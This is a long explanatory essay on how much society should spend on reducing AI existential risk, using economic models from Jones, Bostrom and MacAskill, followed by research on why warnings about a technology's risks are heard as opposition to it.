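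Amodei's argument also requires that people can do something about the risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and that a hugely better world lies beyond the danger. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. If doom were inevitable, studying it would be of little use. Amodei's reason for working on the risks thus depends on a fairly hopeful view of them.

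He also applies the value of information to regulation. Strict rules could destroy economic value and would coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. So for now he favours limited rules while governments learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. Before adopting those, he wants stronger evidence of an imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write rules that might work. In the example, that would mean learning both whether the bad outcome is coming and what the fix is.

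Waiting for evidence of a danger works well if the danger gives some warning. Engineers could study the wreck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and build the next one differently, but nobody could do that after human extinction. Bostrom argues that people must therefore anticipate existential risks and get the precautions right the first time. Amodei's policy of waiting for evidence could fail if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself. It is more likely to work if smaller incidents come first, or if researchers can produce the dangerous behaviour in tests.

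### Why markets supply too little safety

Amodei's argument leaves open why companies wouldn't reduce the risks themselves. In economics, an "externality" is an effect on people who have no part in a transaction, such as factory smoke that drifts over the neighbours. Externalities are a standard reason to expect markets to do too much of something harmful and too little to prevent it.

Suppose the company that launches the example technology collects a fifth of the benefit, or 20. If things go badly, the company goes bankrupt and loses 10, while everyone else loses 290. The launch is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 to the company. The company would still want to launch if the chance of the bad outcome were 50%, even though the expected value for everyone together would then be −100.

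The company also wouldn't pay for the fix. Cutting the total harm from 300 to 50 would still leave it bankrupt, so it would spend 10 and get nothing back, even though the fix would make everyone together 40 better off. A law requiring the company to compensate its victims wouldn't entirely solve this, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

Companies also fail to capture much of the benefit they create. The company in the example ignores four-fifths of it, so it will put too little work into performance as well. But the gap is wider for safety. The company would earn a fifth of what everyone gains from raising the benefit by 10% (1.6 out of 8), but less than a tenth of what everyone gains from halving the risk (3 out of 40).

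Protection against existential risk is an extreme case. Bostrom calls it a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Even a large country that paid for it would get only a small part of the value. A world government would do little better, because most of the people who stand to gain haven't been born. They might gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a slight reduction in risk, but they can't.

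Markets supply some safety. Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win business from large companies, according to Fortune (2026). A business that buys an AI system can notice whether it is reliable and may pay more if it is. But the business gets the same protection from human extinction whether it buys from the most careful developer or the most reckless one. Customers will therefore probably pay for the safety they experience themselves, and the rest is likely to depend on governments, charities and companies willing to spend more on safety than their customers ask.

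### Jones's estimate of what to spend

How much more should society spend? Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to answer this with the standard tools of economics. Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with a rough calculation:

1. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy.
2. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, for each person.
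3. US economic output is about $85,000 per person a year, so avoiding the risk is worth more than everything the country produces in a year.
4. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, people could spread the cost and spend roughly 5% of output (GDP) each year.

Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He uses the pandemic to show that people have already made large sacrifices to avoid a smaller risk of death than the one many experts see in AI, without claiming that 4% was the right amount.

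The rough calculation assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk, which is unlikely. So Jones built a model in which a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life that remains if humanity survives, and β reduces that value slightly because it comes later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar for safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

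s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones first uses figures he considers low. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend almost 2% of GDP on safety.

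His full model treats η as something that changes with spending. In the main case, AI has a one-off 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

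| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
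| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending on safety is highest when safety work is moderately effective. People get little for their money if it works badly, and they need less of it if it works very well.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions too. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 13%. A 10% risk is plausible, given that the median estimate of the existential risk in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on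 the question.

The zeros matter for anyone who thinks that a serious risk always deserves money. Let W be the value of the lives that people could lose to the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. Let ξ be the share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T the number of years before the danger arrives. The best spending is zero if, approximately,

ξ · T · W < 1

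In the main case, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety work were only a fifth as effective, the left-hand side would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing, even though the risk would still be 1% and their lives would be worth just as much. Jones's result thus agrees with the simpler example, in which a study was worthless when nobody could act on it.

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured it. Jones admits this ignorance by giving every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 an equal chance, but another economist could have started from a more pessimistic range. His average of the best spending levels in 10 million imaginary worlds can also differ from the best level for people who don't know which of those worlds they live in. If there is about a one-in-three chance that the right amount is zero, then finding out whether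 AI risks can be reduced should come before spending 8% of GDP on reducing them, and would cost far less.

The direction of Jones's result is more robust than the percentage. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He also told Gilson that even a 1% probability would justify economically large measures, so nobody has to put it at 90% before acting.

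Jones assumes in this model that people will develop AI. In an earlier paper, he asked whether they should, weighing faster economic growth against a one-off chance that AI kills everyone. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. He has therefore argued both that society might accept a large risk from AI and that it should spend enormous sums on reducing that risk. These conclusions are consistent because both follow from valuing human life highly.

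Jones doesn't expect AI companies to spend this much unprompted. He writes that their actions have "huge externalities" and compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. One of his suggestions is to tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### The value of the future

Jones's main estimate excludes future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They contrast this with a well-known argument from longtermists, who think people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

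That argument goes back to Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, which opens with an apparent case for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Settling them one second sooner would therefore seem to do more good than almost any charity.

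Bostrom then turned the argument around. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades costs almost nothing compared with extinction. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make safety their priority and not speed. (Other writers now often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

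Bostrom's argument gives people more reason to reduce the risk of extinction the better they expect the future to be. If a future in which humanity survives has value V, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × V, which is 10 for someone who puts V at 1,000 and 0.1 for someone who puts it at 10. A person who expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness would put V below zero, and by this calculation would have no reason to prevent extinction. Since Bostrom's V depends on technology that lets people settle other stars, his case for caution starts from an extremely favourable view of what technology could do.

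In the 2013 paper, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is fairly safe on the launch pad and would be safe again in space, but in between it is burning through its fuel. If it used less fuel and hovered, it would stay up a little longer and then crash, so it needs enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks that humanity similarly needs more technology, more insight and better coordination, but that the shortest route may not be the safest. He admits one large difference, which is that engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, while nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

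Shulman and Thornley object that Bostrom's argument proves too much, because it implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for even small reductions in existential risk. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on that principle. Bostrom also acknowledges in the 2013 paper that theories that add up value across everyone have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities and infinite values.

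The conclusion is also weaker on a person-affecting view like the one in Bostrom's 2026 model. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody now alive will live to enjoy an advanced civilisation, sudden extinction would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else.

Even someone who accepts the argument should be careful about what they fund. Bostrom worries that new money would go to minor risks that are easy to study with familiar methods. He also warns that people could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, which might increase the total risk. When V is large, successful work on risk is extremely valuable and mistakes are extremely harmful.

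### Survival or a better future?

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the future if humanity survives may matter about as much as making survival more likely. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, calls these two goals Flourishing and Surviving.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, gives the model behind this claim. The expected value of the future is roughly

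S × F

where S is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, and F is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future that people could feasibly achieve. MacAskill's own views are close to S = 80% and F = 10%. With those figures:

- Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.
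- Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk.

The ratio between the two possible gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), which is above 1 whenever F is lower than S. It is about 1.9 when S = 65% and F = 50%, and 9,801 when S = 99% and F = 1%. Someone who thought that survival had a 50% chance (S) but that a surviving future would be 80% as good as possible (F) would get a ratio of 0.25, and should regard survival as the larger problem.

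MacAskill allows that the future could be wonderful by today's standards. He still gives F a low figure because he thinks even a common-sense utopia, with our society's worst flaws gone and plenty of everything people now want, could fall far short of the best that is possible. The 36-fold advantage depends on this claim about moral value, which many readers won't share.

MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds in need of rescue may be worth less than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe therefore has a 38/(38 + 2), or 95%, chance of having done so in a badly run world. The future they have saved has an expected F of only 1.9%, not the 10% they would have assumed beforehand. MacAskill and Trammell admit that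 the correlation could run the other way. For example, if very capable AI takes surprisingly little computing power to produce, the transition would be more dangerous, but future civilization could also achieve more with its resources.

MacAskill and Trammell also expect Flourishing to stay neglected for longer than Surviving. Most people want to survive, and US government figures imply that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone cares as much about putting the resources of other solar systems to their best use. MacAskill and Trammell's rough guess is that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving.

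But nobody knows how to work on it. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for outer space or rights for AI systems would require governments to agree. Some of those questions may not come up until AI is far more advanced, and by then today's work could be irrelevant. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he claims only that the two goals are of similar priority. His caution is justified, because a problem 36 times as large isn't a better use of effort if an hour's work makes a hundredth as much progress on it. Likewise, the benefits in the first example didn't deserve more effort merely because they were larger.

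Part of the disagreement with Bostrom is about definitions. His 2013 paper counts a future as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches advanced technology but can only ever realise a small part of its potential value. A future stuck at 10% of its potential might well qualify. MacAskill and Trammell reserve the term for futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero, which they think is closer to how people use it. Under Bostrom's definition, much of the work they call Flourishing would be work on existential risk.

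Their examples of such work include preventing a few people from using AI to seize power and making sure that advanced AI has good values. Both also aim to prevent something from going wrong. MacAskill's nearest goal is "viatopia", his term for a state of society from which people could find their way to an excellent future without agreeing now on what it looks like. He thinks existential risk would probably be very low in such a society, so people who put Flourishing first would still need somebody to work on reducing that risk.

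## Why do listeners hear a verdict when someone describes a risk?

A person can spend years studying a technology's dangers and still expect it to do more good than harm, yet listeners often assume that person opposes it. One possible reason is that people find it hard to judge risks and benefits separately. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who think a technology is high in risk tend to think it is low in benefit, and vice versa.

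In reality, risk and benefit may well go together. Suppose there are 100 technologies, with 25 in each combination of dangerous or safe and useful or useless. If governments ban 20 of the 25 that are both dangerous and useless, 25 of the 30 remaining dangerous technologies (83%) are useful, compared with half of the 50 safe ones. Someone who learned that a technology still in use was dangerous would then have reason to think it more likely to be useful.

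In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) assumed that risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world, but they didn't measure this, and there are obvious exceptions. Australian students in one of their experiments rated cigarettes above 6 out of 7 for risk and below 2 for benefit, and gave solar power nearly the opposite scores. Few people would disagree with them. A negative correlation between the two ratings therefore doesn't prove that people are confused.

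The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit also doesn't depend on people trying to make their two answers consistent. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked 575 young Swedish adults about 64 activities, from vaccination to skydiving to playing chess. Some rated only the risks, others only the benefits, and a third group rated both. The correlation between the activities' average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people did.

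That rules out one explanation, but separate groups of sensible people would also produce a negative correlation if taking ecstasy really is riskier and less beneficial than getting vaccinated. A better test is to tell people only about a technology's risks and see whether they change their minds about its benefits.

### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use "affect" for a quick feeling that something is good or bad. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues call it a "faint whisper of emotion", much milder than fear. The affect heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging both the risks and benefits of a thing by whether it feels good or bad. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is could try to remember accident statistics, but going by how they feel about it is quicker.

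If this is how people judge technologies, a warning should work in three steps:

1. Someone reads that a technology is dangerous.
2. They start to feel worse about it.
3. When they are next asked about its benefits, they go by that feeling and give a lower rating, although they have learned nothing about the benefits.

A less emotional explanation is that people answer a slightly different question from the one researchers ask. Someone who learns that a drug has bad side effects may call it "less beneficial" because they have subtracted the side effects from the good it does. They would be reporting a net benefit, and their reasoning would be sound. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule out this possibility.

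Their first experiment put some people in a hurry, on the theory that with less time to calculate, they would rely more on their feelings. They asked 54 first-year psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and roller blades. Half of the students had as long as they liked. The others saw a clock run down for 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

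For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

This fits the affect heuristic, but it is fairly weak evidence. Each group had fewer than 30 students, and time pressure sped up their answers by only about a second per item. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, the averages were −0.33 and −0.45, a difference that was only borderline significant.

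The second experiment is closer to hearing a warning. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Within each group, all three texts made the same claim: that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high or that the benefit was low.

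The high-risk text about nuclear power described radiation hazards from mining to waste storage, mentioned Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and warned that the waste contains plutonium that people could turn into weapons. It didn't discuss how much electricity the plants produce. The low-risk text said that the industry had a good safety record and that federal regulators worked at every plant. After reading the low-risk text, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

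Students' responses varied a lot. Each student read three texts, and only half of the readings changed the targeted rating in the intended direction. When one did, the student's other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. So hearing about a risk makes some people think less of a technology's benefits, but many people don't respond this way.

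### A larger test

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the same three technologies, texts and 10-point scales, and again collected ratings before and after people read the texts. They also used a better statistical method, which accounted for each person having rated several technologies.

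The average changes in the rating that the text was *not* about were:

| What the text said | Rating of | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Reading that a technology was dangerous took about one point in ten off its perceived benefits. But reading that it had few benefits didn't make people think it was more dangerous. They hadn't ignored the text, since they lowered their ratings of the benefits considerably. Finucane and colleagues had found a hint of the same pattern, as two of their three low-benefit texts also didn't raise the risk ratings.

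Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about risks may stir up more feeling than news about benefits, and that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, as in the example of the 100 technologies. The second idea can't explain the whole pattern. If people had reasoned that way, they would also have raised their estimate of the benefits when they read that a technology in wide use was risky, but they lowered it.

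The lopsided result is unwelcome for anyone who warns about a technology. A speaker who says only that a technology is dangerous can expect the audience to rate its benefits lower too, but saying only that it is useless probably won't make anyone more afraid of it.

The replication confirms that information about one side of a technology changes opinions about the other, but it doesn't show that feelings are the cause. Slovic and colleagues wrote that the two original experiments "demonstrate that affect influences judgment directly". Efendic and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger. In both versions of the experiment, the researchers changed what people read and recorded how they rated the technology, but they didn't establish that a change in feeling linked the two. People might have calculated a net benefit, or taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".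 Efendic and colleagues also cite research in which the ease of recalling examples affected risk judgments more than feelings did.

The evidence on mood supports the theory only weakly. In the American half of the sample, the link between the two ratings was somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood. Happy people may rely more on shortcuts, which would fit the theory. But earlier researchers had strengthened the link by putting people in a bad mood, and few of the Americans were in one, so the results are hard to compare.

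A second study by Skagerlund and colleagues provides better evidence that a shortcut is involved. They gave university students a series of mental tests and found that the negative link between risk and benefit was weaker in students who were good at cognitive reflection, which means noticing that an intuitive answer is wrong and overriding it. If the link came from careful calculation, we would expect it to be at least as strong in the more reflective students.

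### Does the probability help?

Giving a small probability may do little to keep a speaker from sounding hostile if the harm is frightening. Slovic and colleagues describe research in which people facing an emotionally powerful outcome hardly cared whether its probability was 99% or 1%. They also report that toxicologists paid attention to the dose of a cancer-causing chemical, while the public was more likely to think any exposure was quite risky.

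A listener who reacts to a possible loss and ignores how likely it is would reject the technology in the earlier worked example even if the chance of loss were only 1%. Such a listener may well assume that a speaker who mentions the loss has rejected the technology too.

The way a speaker expresses the probability also matters. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. Some read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% of this group refused the discharge. Others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, and only 21% refused. The two statements describe the same risk, but follow-up studies showed that the first made people picture violent patients, while the second made them picture one person who would probably harm nobody.

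All of these experiments are about how people judge the technology or the patient. Readers in the two technology experiments didn't have to guess what the writer believed, and a reader could lower a rating of nuclear power's benefits without forming any opinion about the writer. Someone who has come to think worse of a technology will probably assume that the person who told them about its dangers thinks badly of it too, but the experiments don't test this. Listeners may also hear a verdict for a different reason, which has to do with how conversation works.

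### Suggesting something without saying it

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that people routinely communicate more than their words mean. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The letter contains no criticism, but any reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy.

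Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. He thought that listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful and relevant and giving as much information as the conversation requires. The reader of the reference can reason as follows:

1. The teacher knows that I want to hear about the student's philosophy.
2. The teacher has taught this student, so ignorance can't explain the silence.
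3. If the teacher didn't want to help, there would be no letter.
4. So the teacher must have an opinion that they would rather not write down, and it must be a bad one.

A talk about a technology's risks can work in the same way. Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether the country should build nuclear power stations, and the adviser talks for half an hour about nothing but meltdowns. The minister wanted an overall judgement, and the adviser presumably had one, so the adviser's silence about electricity, like the teacher's silence about philosophy, sounds like an unfavourable judgement.

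A bridge inspector who submits ten pages on cracks and rust isn't suggesting that the bridge should never have been built. The owner asked about defects, so a page on the convenience of crossing the river would be out of place. But if the inspector read the same ten pages aloud at a public meeting about whether to build another bridge, listeners could infer that the inspector opposed it. What listeners infer from a list of dangers therefore depends on what they wanted to know.

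Implicatures also differ from the literal meaning of a sentence because a speaker can withdraw them, which Grice called cancelling. Someone who says "it is dangerous, and I am for it" first says something that might suggest opposition, then makes clear that they aren't opposed. The two halves are consistent because the first is about a possible harm and the second is about an overall verdict. Saying "it is bad on balance, and it is good on balance" would be a contradiction, because both halves are overall verdicts.

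Context can also cancel an implicature. The inspector's job is to look for problems, so listeners don't take a list of problems as an overall verdict. A study can prevent the same inference by stating at the start that it won't assess the benefits, and Dario Amodei does so by explaining why he says so little about AI's benefits.

However, withdrawing the suggestion may not undo its effect on the audience. In the original experiment, Finucane and colleagues told students who were about to read about a technology's risks that it also had some benefits, which the text wouldn't cover. That should have stopped anyone from taking silence about the benefits to mean there were none. Yet in the high-risk groups, the average rating of the benefits still fell for all three technologies. This suggests that a brief disclaimer isn't enough, though a stronger statement, such as "I am for it", might have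 worked better than admitting to *some* benefits.

### When listeners work out too much

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* reviews a serious objection to Grice's account of how listeners work out what a speaker is suggesting. The same reasoning can also produce suggestions that nobody made. For example, people who say "some athletes smoke" usually suggest that not all athletes do, and the standard explanation is that they would have said "all" if they had believed it. But "several" would also have been more informative than "some", and hardly anyone who says "some" is suggesting that it is false that several do.

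The objection applies neatly to warnings. Suppose that a scientist tells a newspaper that a new technology could cause a serious accident, and says nothing else. Three readers might reason like this:

- If she thought the benefits were greater than the risks, she would have said so. She must think they aren't.
- If she thought the technology should be banned, she would have said so. She must think it shouldn't be.
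- If she had reached an overall verdict, she would have told us. She must be undecided.

Each reader uses the same kind of argument, and at most one of them is right. Grice allowed that a remark could have several possible explanations, in which case what it suggests is indefinite. Readers who hear opposition in the scientist's remark have chosen the first of the three arguments, though nothing she said favors it. They may have chosen it because the danger made them feel bad about the technology, or because they already thought of her as an opponent.

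The scientist may also have suggested nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who implicates something means it, whereas a listener can infer things the speaker never meant. A heavy cough is good evidence that someone is ill, even if the person coughing isn't suggesting it. Likewise, a warning might be good evidence that the scientist opposes the technology, even if she was only answering a question about accidents.

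Listeners have some reason to be suspicious. Grice observed that a person can say something true while suggesting something false, and a suggestion is easy to deny. An opponent of a technology who doesn't want to argue for a ban can list its dangers, let the audience draw the conclusion, and later protest that they only mentioned some facts. Supporters can do the same with benefits. In a bitter dispute, listeners would be naive to assume that everyone is trying to be as informative as possible.

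### Wording as evidence

The choice between two accurate descriptions can reveal an opinion. Grice imagines a reviewer who could have written that a singer sang "Home, Sweet Home" but writes instead that she produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to its score. Readers will wonder why the reviewer avoided the word "sang" and conclude that the performance was dreadful.

If a machine works properly four times out of five, one engineer may say that it works 80% of the time and another that it fails 20% of the time. Both descriptions give a listener the same information about the machine, but an engineer's choice between them might also be evidence of whether that engineer supports it. Suppose that 30% of engineers oppose the machine and the rest support it, and that 70% of opponents but only 40% of supporters would choose to talk about failures. Out of 100 engineers, 21 opponents and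 28 supporters would do so. The chance that an engineer who says "fails 20% of the time" is an opponent is therefore 21 out of 49, or 43%, compared with 30% for engineers overall.

It can be reasonable to react to wording, but in this case the engineer is still more likely to be a supporter. If the company's reporting form requires failure rates, everyone will talk about failures, and listeners can't infer anyone's opinion from the wording.

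Precautions can also suggest danger, so they may make people more worried even as they make them safer. Suppose one lake in ten is dangerous to swim in, and the council puts warning signs at 80% of the dangerous lakes and 20% of the safe ones. A swimmer who sees a sign should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 31%. The sign hasn't made the lake more dangerous, and it has probably prevented harm by keeping people out of the water. If the law required a sign at every lake, a sign would be no reason for extra concern.

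The low-risk text about nuclear power may contain an example. It mentioned the heavy regulation and the inspectors at every plant to reassure readers, and on average it did. But across the three technologies, readers rated the risk higher after reading a low-risk text in 13% of cases. Some may have wondered why a safe industry needed so much oversight. The higher ratings may also be noise, because people don't always give the same number when they rate something twice on a 10-point scale.

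### How much should a listener infer?

Bayes' rule gives the general method for this kind of problem. It tells people how far to change their minds when they get new evidence. Let O mean that a speaker opposes a technology, S that they support it, and R that they talk mainly about its risks. Then the probability that someone who talks mainly about risks is an opponent is

P(O | R) = P(R | O) · P(O) / [P(R | O) · P(O) + P(R | S) · P(S)]

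Here P(O) is the share of speakers who are opponents, and P(R | O) is the share of opponents who talk mainly about risks.

Suppose 30% of the people who speak publicly about a technology oppose it and 70% support it, and that 90% of opponents talk mainly about its risks, compared with 30% of supporters. Out of 100 speakers, 27 opponents and 21 supporters talk mainly about risks. A listener who hears one of these 48 people should put the chance that the speaker opposes the technology at 27 out of 48, or about 56%.

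This is a big change from 30%, so a listener who drew no conclusion from such a talk would be ignoring good evidence. But 44% of the people giving these talks are supporters. A listener who felt sure that the speaker was an opponent might be confusing the share of opponents who talk mainly about risks, which is 90%, with the share of such speakers who are opponents.

What matters is how much more often opponents talk this way than supporters do. In the example, they do so three times as often. In other settings the difference could be much larger or disappear, as in these invented cases, which all start with 30% of speakers opposed:

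| Setting | Opponents who talk mainly about risks | Supporters who do | Chance that such a speaker is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debate | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| Someone asked for an overall verdict | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| A professional safety researcher at work | 99% | 98% | 30% |

In the second case, the speaker resembles the adviser who answered the minister with half an hour on meltdowns. Few supporters would answer like that, so it is reasonable to hear a verdict. But safety researchers talk about risks because it is their job. Supporters and opponents in that job would give almost the same talks, so a talk barely changes the probability that the speaker opposes the technology.

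The probability that a speaker is an opponent also depends on the starting share of opponents. If 10% of speakers were opponents, a talk mainly about risks in a public debate would raise the probability to 25%. If 60% were, the same talk would raise it to 82%. Two listeners who reason equally well could therefore hear the same talk and disagree about the speaker because they started with different ideas of how common opposition is.

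Hearing the same person again is also weaker evidence than it seems. A listener who treated each talk as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 56% to 79% after a second talk and to 92% after a third. That would be right only if each speaker chose a new topic for every talk. If some people always talk about risks because of their job or interests, the second and third talks add no evidence, and the listener's estimate should stay at 56%.

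Journalists can weaken the evidence further. Suppose a newspaper prints only the alarming parts of half the talks that weren't mainly about risks. Then 95% of opponents and 65% of supporters would appear to talk mainly about risks, and the chance that a speaker who appeared to do so was an opponent would be only 39%. Readers who didn't know about the editing would still think it was 56%.

Speakers can avoid being mistaken for opponents by saying what they think overall, but how well this works depends on how many opponents would say the same thing. If 95% of supporters would say they were for the technology, and only 10% of opponents would pretend to be, saying so would lower the chance that a speaker is an opponent from 56% to about 12%. If 80% of opponents would also say it, because "I'm not against this technology" had become a common way to begin an attack, the chance would fall only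 to 52%. A statement that opponents would be reluctant to make, such as support for a particular project they want to stop, is therefore more convincing than general praise.

Bayes' rule and the affect heuristic both predict that warnings will make people suspect opposition, but they differ on how much the speaker's job should matter. A listener who follows Bayes' rule will conclude much less from a safety inspector's warning than from the same warning by someone free to choose the topic, but a listener who goes by feeling will react to the danger and may treat the two speakers alike. Researchers could test this by giving people identical texts under different authors' names and asking what each author thinks of the technology. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues varied the author.

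A listener who knows that a speaker is a safety researcher still needs a starting estimate of how likely the speaker is to oppose the technology, and 30% may be wrong. If opponents were twice as likely as supporters to choose the job, 46% of safety researchers would be opponents. But people who are undecided or optimistic about a technology also have good reasons to choose the job, which would lower the figure. We can only learn which effect is stronger by asking the researchers.

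## What do people who warn about a technology think of it overall?

Several groups have asked AI researchers about both the dangers of AI and its overall effect. Many of the researchers take the dangers seriously and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The survey asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

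About 68% of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and this group made up a third of everyone who answered. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Someone who hears a researcher describe a serious risk of extinction needs the reverse figure, which is how many of the people who see such a risk are optimists. It follows from the published results:

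| Chance given to extremely bad outcomes | Share of all participants | Share of these who thought good outcomes more likely than bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 58% | 57% |
| Less than 5% | 42% | 84% |
| Everyone | 100% | 68% |

A listener who learns that a researcher puts the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that the researcher is an optimist from 68% to 57%. Such a forecast is weak evidence of pessimism, and a listener who assumed the researcher was a pessimist would be wrong more often than right.

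These figures are about what people believe, and people who speak publicly about a risk may be more pessimistic than colleagues who privately agree that it exists. Someone can also think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones without thinking the technology is good on balance. For example, someone who saw an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 500 would count as an optimist here, even though the expected value is −20.

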